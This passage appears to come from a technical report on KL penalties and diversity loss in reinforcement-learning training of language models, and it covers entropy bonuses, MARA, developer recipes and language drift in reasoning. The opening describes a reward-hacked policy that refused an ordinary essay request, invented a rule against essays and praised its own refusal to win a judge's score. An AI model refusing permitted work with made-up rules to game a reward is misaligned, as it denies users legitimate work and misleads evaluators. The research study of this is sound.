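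Liu and colleagues found the most elaborate fluent exploit in experiments with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges also got very high scores from the gold judge, which could be mistaken for a solution to reward hacking. The researchers read 100 responses from one policy and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, for example, the policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note saying it had been right to refuse.

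That policy also won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public creative-writing test, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Liu and colleagues trained it without a KL penalty, so we don't know whether one would have prevented the trick. A check for garbled text would not have caught it, since the refusals were in readable English. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still gave the refusals high scores.

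## Why a penalised model still loses variety

The KL penalty can fail to preserve variety, although developers often count on it for both variety and fluency. The optimum of the penalised objective gives some probability to everything the reference model can write, but that probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the optimum itself contains very little variety, so a policy that collapses may be a correct solution to the objective.

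### Why good responses disappear from the optimum

At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by more than 10⁴³. A reward model almost never gives two different texts the same score, and a gap of 0.1 may be only noise, so the model can almost stop producing one of two equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus has the same problem. Raising β keeps both answers but also keeps worse ones, such as the mediocre B in the four-response example.

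A checker that returns only 1 or 0 removes these small differences, but responses with equal reward still keep the ratio they had under the reference model, as A and C do. If the reference model wrote A a thousand times as often as C, the optimal model would too, and lowering β would not change that. The optimal model's correct answers are therefore only as varied as the reference model's.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

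GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It adds these steps to an ordinary training update:

1. Sample a batch of responses from the policy and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ for a good response, either a fixed number or a high percentile of the batch's scores.
3. Among the responses that score at least τ, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
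4. Replace the reward of every response y that scores at least τ with r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
5. Leave all other rewards as they were, and update the policy with the usual KL penalty.

The new reward is higher for good responses that the reference model rarely writes. Putting it into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) e^(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. Without D in the example, MARA at β = 0.1 raises C's reward from 1.0 to 1.07, and A and C each get a share of 0.49.

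Including D makes the result less attractive. D is gibberish, but the flawed scorer gives it 1.5, so it counts as a good response when the threshold is 1.0. With A as the anchor, A, C and D become equally likely. This calculation is original to this report, not taken from GX-Chen and colleagues.

| β | D's share, KL penalty alone | True reward | D's share, with MARA | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
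| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The reference model's influence kept D rare, and MARA removes that influence among the accepted responses. At β = 0.05 MARA still helps, because it also discards D's inflated score and treats D as no better than A. But real text contains many strings like D. If a scorer accepted a thousand gibberish strings for every good answer, the optimum would be almost entirely gibberish. A short training run might never sample those strings, so the risk depends on how long training lasts and how reliable the scorer is.

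GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with a reliable scorer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a random integer, either 1 or 2, using several values of β, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. All but one of the models trained without MARA ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to write. Many of the models trained with MARA wrote the two numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

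They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and evaluated it on creative prompts with a different reward model. RLOO, one of the comparison methods, is a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. MARA has a version for each direction of the KL penalty.

| Model | Score from second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of response |
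| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA gave the best scores and the most varied wording, but it did not restore variety of meaning, which fell in every trained model. The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of response are about 0.25, so only the forward version has a fairly clear gain on that measure. Even ordinary training made the wording more varied, so whether a model has lost variety depends on whether one measures wording or meaning.

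### Matching how people's preferences divide

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference model's influence for another reason. They want a model's answers to reflect how people are split on matters of taste. At β = 1, the KL optimum multiplies the odds implied by the reward by the odds under the reference model. Suppose people prefer tea to coffee by 60% to 40%, but the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time. The odds of coffee over tea are then 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, so the trained policy recommends coffee 86% of the time even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

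In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model almost never gives one of the answers and the trained policy doesn't either. Llama-2-7B often gave one response in a pair sampled from it nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect length is part of the cause, since longer responses tend to have much lower probabilities.

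The policy they want is

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^r

They ask which function R(π(y)), added to the reward, makes this policy optimal. For the best policy, the derivative of π(r + R(π)) with respect to π must be the same for every response, which gives r + (πR)′ = constant. In the target policy, r equals log π plus a constant, so (πR)′ = −log π + constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

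The two constants do not affect which policy is best, so the objective reduces to E[r(y) − log π(y)], the reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. This weight follows from the usual formula for annotators' choices, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other.

This objective has no term that distinguishes gibberish from fluent text. In the four-response example, it assigns probabilities of 0.23 each to A and C, 0.14 to B and 0.39 to D. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The entropy version produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

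They therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is at least α:

- if π_ref(y) ≥ α, the objective uses r(y) − log π(y)
- if π_ref(y) < α, it uses r(y) − log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

With α = 0.05 in the example, A and C get 0.38 each, B gets 0.23 and D gets 0.00006. Unlike MARA, this method ignores differences in reference probability only among responses that are plausible under the reference model. Choosing α for real text is harder, because almost every long response has a tiny probability. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which make sense only if the training program applied them token by token.

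Xiao and colleagues report improvements of 29% and 41% in "alignment with human preferences", but no people judged the results. The figures are reductions in the KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds on the same pairs of responses, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The odds between two particular texts are also a rough measure of opinion, since a model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings. In the run behind the 41% figure, matching preferences more closely did not make the output more varied overall. Responses were about twice as long as under the KL penalty, and the policy's entropy was slightly lower (1.71 against 1.85).

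### Entropy bonuses without a reference model

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They trained the 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They divided the bonus by response length and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimised the reward model regardless of the weight of the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, training was stable, but the bonus contributed little, since a run without it won about 50% of comparisons, close to the 50–55% of well-tuned runs with a KL penalty. The supervised model won 30–35%. Every run of the larger model with an entropy bonus ended up worse than the supervised model, even at a twentieth of the learning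 rate that worked with the KL penalty.

Entropy fell and then levelled off in the good runs, but rose in the runs that over-optimised. Because most possible strings are gibberish, a policy can get a larger entropy bonus by drifting towards gibberish. Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalising entropy, which worked for the smaller model. With the larger model, the penalty either prevented learning or failed to stop over-optimisation.

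The KL penalty was not fully reliable either, since small changes in β could ruin a run. Entropy-based training can work when the model doesn't generate its own training text. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a successful method that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons without a reference model, is closely related to the objective that failed here. They suggest that the fixed data partly fill the role of a reference model.

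### When training narrows the policy further than the optimum

The formula for π\* does not fully explain the experiment with 1s and 2s. The starting model was more likely to write 1 than 2, and the optimum keeps that preference, yet a few runs produced models that wrote only 2s. Something in the training process must have changed the ratio of 1s to 2s.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising the average reward. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per response and follow the exact gradient. The ratio between two responses then changes according to

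d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is a response's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two equally good responses have the same a, but the likelier one gets a bigger push because the policy samples it more often. It then becomes likelier still.

The four-response example without D shows how strong this effect can be (this calculation is also original). When training without a penalty begins, A is twice as likely as C. By the time B has fallen to 1%, A is about 14 times as likely as C, although both earn the same reward. The ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because a shrinks towards zero as the average reward approaches 1. If every response earned the same reward, nothing would change, so the effect occurs only when some responses earn less than others.

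A KL penalty restores the 2-to-1 ratio if training reaches the penalised optimum, although Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable and say that the penalty only opposes it. But the penalty may work very slowly. When A is 14 times as likely as C, it lowers A's reward relative to C's by β log 7, which is only 0.002 at β = 0.001. A real run could easily end before this difference had much effect, and sampling noise could hide it.

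Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The likelier response no longer gets a bigger push for being likelier, and the gradient becomes

Σ r(y) ∇ log p(y)

This is what supervised training would use if each response appeared in the data in proportion to its reward. The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reward, provided no reward is negative. In the four-response example, A and C get 0.25 each, B gets 0.125 and D gets 0.375. Adding 10 to every reward would make the four probabilities nearly equal. The method therefore suits a checker with a meaningful zero better than a reward model, whose scores have no natural zero.

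In practice the training program estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 responses give one correct answer and 4 give another, the reward for the first answer becomes 1.33 and the reward for the second becomes 4. Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, all of which are known. Every method they tested used a KL penalty.

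| Task | Valid answers found, GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of 4 samples found only 17.6% of the answers. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same outcome. In an essay task, every response in a group is usually unique, so the method would scale them all equally and have no effect.

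### Sharpening on easy and hard problems

Losing variety can also mean that a policy solves fewer problems when it gets many attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study sharpening, in which training makes a model more accurate on a single attempt by concentrating on solutions it could already find. Their remedy, in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, is to reward success within k attempts, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k if a single attempt succeeds with probability p.

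A small increase in p raises this chance by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the best policy under a KL penalty has the usual form, with β replaced by a different value for each problem:

β_eff = β / [k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)]

Here p\* is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. With k = 4, the penalty is 250β for a problem with p\* = 0.9 and about β/3 for one with p\* = 0.1. Training therefore leaves the policy close to the reference model on easy problems and changes it more on hard ones.

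This adjustment doesn't help C, which still receives the same reward as A. The method controls which problems training concentrates on, but it doesn't make the probabilities of different correct answers to the same problem more equal.

A developer can estimate the reference model's success rate on each problem once, calculate β_eff from it, and then use an ordinary training algorithm. Matrenok and colleagues did this with two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Ordinary training usually gave the largest gain on a single attempt, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt but did better with many. It also matched an existing method that must generate at least k new responses to every problem at each update.

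### Which strategies survive as the penalty vanishes

Many developers use a very small β, which can have a very different effect from no penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where a policy first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. With β exactly zero, training on a problem leaves only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If β is positive and approaches zero, all valid strategies survive in their original proportions. This result describes fully trained policies, so a real run with a tiny β may still end up closer to the zero-β case.

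On problems outside the training set, a strategy can disappear even with the penalty. For each strategy, Cheng and colleagues add up the training problems it solves, giving more weight to those that resemble the new problem. As β approaches zero, only the strategies with the highest weighted total survive. Suppose three training problems resemble a new problem equally, and algebra solves all three while exhaustive search solves two. The trained policy then uses only algebra on the new problem, even if only exhaustive search would solve it. The proof assumes that the training problems share none of the features the policy uses, which is rarely true of real problems.

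Cheng and colleagues also looked for this narrowing in a real model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, and used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with training. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

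About 13% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen samples are too few to show that such a strategy was new, since the original model might use it only once in a hundred attempts.

A change in how often a model uses rare strategies matters most when the model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts. If training cuts the rate to once in 10,000, that chance drops to 10%, while accuracy on a single attempt barely changes. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, particularly in mathematics, training raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and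 the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

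## With checkable answers: keeping, weakening or dropping the penalty

Many developers who train models on mathematics and code now leave the KL penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the main argument:

1. In training from human feedback, the penalty keeps the policy close to the text on which the reward model is accurate.
2. A rule-based checker does not learn from a sample of text, so it stays accurate however far the policy moves.
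3. With such a checker, the penalty therefore has nothing to protect.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" sets β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero in Dr. GRPO, its modified version of GRPO. This saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs, and the paper suggests that it may also improve results.

### How well a checker replaces the penalty

The second premise is too strong. A checker that applies the same rule to every response can still accept wrong answers, as in Moya and colleagues' digit task. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a milder case, in which the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained more empty sections.

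A checker's random errors matter less than errors that consistently favor one kind of wrong answer. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, at random. Correct answers receive 0.7 more reward on average, so the KL optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(0.7/β). At β = 0.04 that is a factor of about 40 million, and the random errors hardly matter. But if the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, that answer receives at least as much reward as a correct one, and the optimum does not make it any less likely relative to a correct one.

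*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a penalty in a simplified model where every response is either good or bad. A penalty on the overall share of bad responses moves their log-odds back towards the reference model's, at a speed proportional to β and to the gap. For example, if the reference model is wrong 60% of the time and training has cut the error rate to 20%, the penalty pushes it back up. If a faulty checker has instead raised the error rate to 90%, the penalty pushes it down. The penalty helps only when training is making the policy worse than the reference model.

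Training without a penalty can also go wrong when the checker is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and grouped the problems by the model's initial accuracy. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%. The breakdown has no figures for a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have helped.

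### How far a reasoning model needs to move

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty for a different reason. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a policy that learns to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from the starting model. This argument also assumes that the policy benefits from moving so far.

A policy can become accurate without moving far from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy can always solve it by giving only the reference model's correct responses, in their original proportions. The KL is then log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. At β = 0.04, GRPO's original default, the penalty is 0.28, well below a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

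New writing habits can lead to a much larger penalty. If the policy diverges by only 0.01 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens has a KL of 100 nats. The penalty is then 4 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for any correct answer, but only 0.1 at β = 0.001. *DAPO*'s argument against the penalty therefore holds at the older default but is much weaker when the coefficient is small.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, argues that under GRPO the policy moves far from the starting model even with the penalty. That makes the penalty look useless, but it also means it wasn't holding the policy back. GRPO's usual k3 estimate may be partly responsible, because it pushes the policy only weakly away from text that the reference model would almost never write.

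*Magistral* also calls the resources used by the reference model unjustified. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, and it has to compute a probability for every token the policy generates.

*DAPO* raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. It attributes the gain to five changes, such as filtering out problems that the model always or never solves. It also removed the KL penalty but does not count this among the five, so the result is poor evidence that removing the penalty helped.

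### What developers do

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models from January 2025, both kept a KL penalty, but developers gradually dropped it after *DAPO*, as Ma, Pu and colleagues note in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026). The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes Kimi's version as a k2 penalty. Lambert says the later Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

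The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that recent large open systems have converged on omitting the penalty, and Mellum2 also omits it. *MiMo* (2025), *GLM-4.5* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026) report doing the same for models with openly available weights.

| Recipe | KL penalty in reasoning training | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues | none | a rule-based checker removes the need |
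| *DAPO* | none | long reasoning moves far from the starting model |
| *MiMo* | none | better results with no loss of stability |
| *Magistral* | none | the policy moves far anyway, and the reference model is costly |
| *Olmo 3* | none | freer updates, with no over-optimisation or instability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies by subject | a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics |
| *GLM-5* | none | faster improvement |

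The table covers only developers who publish their methods, so it may not reflect the training methods that companies keep private. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's post on its o1 model and DeepSeek's report on R1 both conceal key details of training.

The newest recipes limit a different kind of drift. The generation and training software can give the same token slightly different probabilities, and the policy may have changed since it wrote the response. *GLM-5* ignores any token for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. (This limit is labelled β in the report, but it is not a KL coefficient.) *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores below-average responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that wrote them. These rules make each update more reliable but don't restrict where the policy ends up.

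Lambert attributes this shift to the growth of tool use, where a response can run to 20 or more turns. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, training was stable below 5 turns and became less stable past 10. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits the penalty (β = 0). In Shah and colleagues' experiments with out-of-date samples, however, keeping a penalty worked better.

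Developers who drop the penalty still need to deal with garbled text. *GLM-4.5* describes a final stage of training to reduce language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the model learns very slowly from penalties for them during ordinary training. The developers instead collected prompts likely to trigger the faults and penalised them in the responses to those prompts.

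### Experiments with the coefficient

Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with the older default of 0.04. The smaller value gave higher scores for classifying images (56.3 against 53.9), answering questions about them (65.8 against 63.6) and locating objects (31.4 against 30.7), but a slightly lower score on a fourth measure. With the larger value, responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, which a stronger penalty is supposed to prevent.

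In the visual-spatial experiments, training without a penalty easily collapsed, while a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented it. At that value, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01, so the penalty is very unlikely to have changed which level of accuracy was optimal. It more likely steadied the updates. This is only a guess, but the k3 estimate might explain both the effect of such a small coefficient and the satellite result. Its gradient is extremely large for tokens that the policy has almost stopped using, which could make a tiny coefficient effective and a larger one unstable.

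*Where to Look* (2026) tested models that explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint. One model succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO, 15.0% after training with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.05 and 9.4% after training with β = 0.01. Training lowered the success rate at both settings, but less with the stronger penalty.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found the opposite on mathematics, where a smaller β gave better and more stable results. However, they used an unusual reference distribution. They raised the starting model's probabilities to a power, which made its likely responses even likelier, and penalised distance from this new distribution.

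Mittal and colleagues also removed the checker and rewarded only the log-probability of the response under the starting model. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on a standard mathematics test peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. Training on correct answers ended at 66.9%. The likelihood reward was higher for short responses. When they fixed the length and left the end token out of the calculation, final accuracy was 60.0%.

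### Replacing the reference model during training

A developer can keep the penalty and still let the policy move far from its starting point by resetting the reference model. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, copies the current policy into the reference model when the reward stops improving. The two models are then identical, so the penalty drops to zero and the policy can move again. Ackermann and colleagues explain that resets were originally meant to stop the KL term from dominating the reward.

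If each stage reaches its optimum, resets have the same effect as a smaller β. For example, if the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time, β is 0.5 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4. The success rate rises to 45% after the first stage, 86% after the second and 98% after the third.

Resets therefore gradually remove the penalty's protection against a bad scorer. In the four-response example with β = 0.5, the probability of the gibberish response D rises from 0.0005 after the first stage to 0.05 after five and 0.88 after ten. An accurate checker would give D no reward, and resets would then make it rarer.

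When Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to write summaries, no fixed β matched resets, possibly because real runs don't reach the optimum at each stage. Zhang and Ba change the reference model more gradually, using a slowly moving average of the policy's parameters, so that it follows the policy continuously with a delay.

### Correcting the policy's own responses

Ma and colleagues replace the fixed reference with corrections to what the policy has just written. Their method adds these steps to ordinary training:

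1. The policy answers a question.
2. The original model sees the question and the answer, and in the coding experiments also the reward. It copies the answer if it is right and otherwise makes the smallest correction it can.
3. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward than the first one, training also raises the policy's probability of producing it.

A good answer therefore causes almost no pull, even if the original model was very unlikely to produce it. In one coding example, correcting an indexing error raised the reward from −0.3 to 1.0.

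The researchers compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chat and programming tasks. With the fixed penalty, the KL and the reward both levelled off early. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed, even though the programming reward came from running tests. With corrections, both the reward and the KL kept rising.

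The conditions suited the new method. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with a default KL coefficient began to collapse, then tuned the coefficient to make training stable. Training without a penalty might not have collapsed at a lower learning rate.

They also compared the method with *DAPO* on a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. Average accuracy on four tests was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with *DAPO* and 33.0% with corrections. The relative gain over *DAPO* is therefore about 13%. The 30.8% that the paper presents as its advantage over *DAPO* is the gain over the model before training. The paper also lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the *DAPO* run, although *DAPO* itself has no KL penalty.

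The corrections increased training time by 48%. They also gave the policy better answers to learn from, which neither adding nor removing a KL penalty does. Some of the improvement could therefore come from those answers, and the comparison can't separate their effect from the benefit of dropping the fixed reference.

### Forgetting other skills

A checker for mathematics measures nothing about translation or conversation, so a policy could lose those skills without losing any reward. OpenAI met this problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained on human feedback. As Lambert describes, the developers added a term for ordinary text to the objective:

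E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[log π(x)]

The last average is over documents x from the original training data, and γ sets its weight. This term was meant to reverse drops in performance on public language tests. A KL penalty compares the models only on responses to the training prompts, so if those prompts are all about mathematics, it protects other skills indirectly at best. The extra term acts directly on the kinds of text in the documents.

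More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than one might expect, even without a penalty. Lambert reports that in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one on the new task, and found that it explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions with a small KL, which the researchers attributed to training on the policy's own samples. Whether training also made bad responses less likely had no noticeable effect.

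The four-response example, without D, shows what a nearby solution means. A policy that gives only correct answers and keeps A and C in their original ratio has a reverse KL of 1.20 nats. Always answering A has a KL of 1.61 nats and always answering C has 2.30, though all three policies earn the full reward. A policy that learns from its own samples usually starts by reinforcing answers it already gives, whereas supervised training can teach it someone else's answers, even ones it was very unlikely to give.

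Lambert cites a navigation experiment in which researchers trained a model with compass directions and tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%.

The close correlation between forgetting and the KL in *RL's Razor* can support either keeping or dropping the penalty. It suggests that reducing the KL should help, but an explicit penalty may add little if training on the policy's own samples already keeps the KL small. The correlation also doesn't prove that forcing the KL down would preserve old skills. *Magistral* supports dropping the penalty, since text-only training without one kept or improved the model's ability to understand images, follow instructions and call software functions.

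*GLM-5* reports more of a problem. Its developers trained in several stages with different goals and warn that each stage can erode what the earlier ones taught. They therefore finish with a stage that uses saved models from the earlier stages as teachers. For each token, the usual advantage gives way to

log [π_teacher(y_t) / π(y_t)]

*GLM-5* drops the KL term while the model learns to reason, then uses a KL term as the entire objective to recover lost skills. In this later stage, each token's value is the natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the policy's. This is the k1 estimate with its sign reversed and a teacher in place of the reference model. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.1, the value is +1.61 and training makes the token more likely.

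*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines separately trained specialists in a similar way, by training one new model to minimise a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences to each specialist. Its developers compute each divergence over the full vocabulary because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

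## Written reasoning: readable, but does it match what the model does?

A change in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is harder to detect with tests than the loss of a skill such as translation, because the answers can stay correct. People read this reasoning to check the model's work and look for signs of misbehaviour, so it has to be both readable and faithful, meaning that it matches what the model then does. A term that makes reasoning more readable can make it less faithful.

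### Why a reward for the answer lets the reasoning drift

A checker that scores only the answer gives clear and garbled reasoning the same reward if both lead to the right answer. Training still changes the reasoning, because a policy-gradient update raises the probability of every token in a successful response. If that response happens to contain an odd abbreviation, the abbreviation becomes more likely, along with the steps that led to the answer.

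Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that drift has no upper limit under such a reward. They define drift as the forward KL from human writing to the policy. Supervised training limits drift because it ties the policy to a fixed distribution of texts.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the drift can come from the answers alone. If a policy reasons exactly as people do, and people who reason that way answer correctly 90% of the time, then a policy that is right 99.9999% of the time has drifted by only 1.06 nats, all of it in the answers. The drift becomes infinite only as accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers can account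 for the drift, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by correct answers would no longer mean what it appears to mean. They have not tested the theorem experimentally.

Their experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on school mathematics, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The test builds on work such as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which argues that reasoning should also be judged by how well weaker models can use it.

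For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse with reasoning from reinforcement learning than with reasoning from supervised training, even at similar accuracy. One Llama model, for example, referred to the cost of grooming as the cost of a dog. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that drift comes from learning tasks that are new to the model. This explanation is plausible, but three small models and one dataset are not enough evidence to establish it.

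### A reward for staying in one language

The best-known case of drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The KL penalty in training was very weak, since β was 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps for 10,400 steps. If each of those 26 stages had reached its optimum, the result would match a single run with β of about 0.00004.

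For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

(number of reasoning words in the target language) / (total number of reasoning words)

If 90 of a response's 100 words are in the target language, the response receives an extra reward of 0.9. The measure only checks which language the words are in, so nonsense written entirely in the target language receives the full extra reward of 1.

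The developers tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The developers kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

The cost can be much higher in a language the model knows less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics in Ukrainian. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the model had switched almost entirely to English. The researchers then tried three ways of preventing the switch:

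| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Plus 0.5 × share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Plus 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Discarding responses that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

All three kept the reasoning mostly in Ukrainian but lost about half of the improvement in accuracy. The switch to English happens because the model sometimes reasons in English during training and is right more often when it does, so training reinforces English. Harder problems make the switch more likely. When the researchers added some to a Korean training set, a Qwen model's share of Korean words fell from 94.0% to 14.5% on the easier test, and its accuracy on the harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

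The language reward has to change the best policy here, because English reasoning earns more of the task reward. At the accuracies in the table, English reasoning earns about 0.71 per problem, and Ukrainian reasoning earns 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.816 = 1.03. A weight just above 0.1 would have been enough to make Ukrainian the better choice. If the model reasoned equally well in both languages, the language reward would only break a tie, without lowering the task reward.

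Other results mostly fit this pattern. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a consistency reward lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models trained on several languages learned to reason in the language of the prompt, even in languages absent from that training, but models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 6.6 percentage points higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an exception, in which a small model completely lost the target language under an accuracy-only reward and a consistency term restored it with no loss of accuracy. A consistency reward works only if the initial model sometimes uses the target language, since training can't reinforce output the model never produces.

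### Is mixed or garbled reasoning useful to the model?

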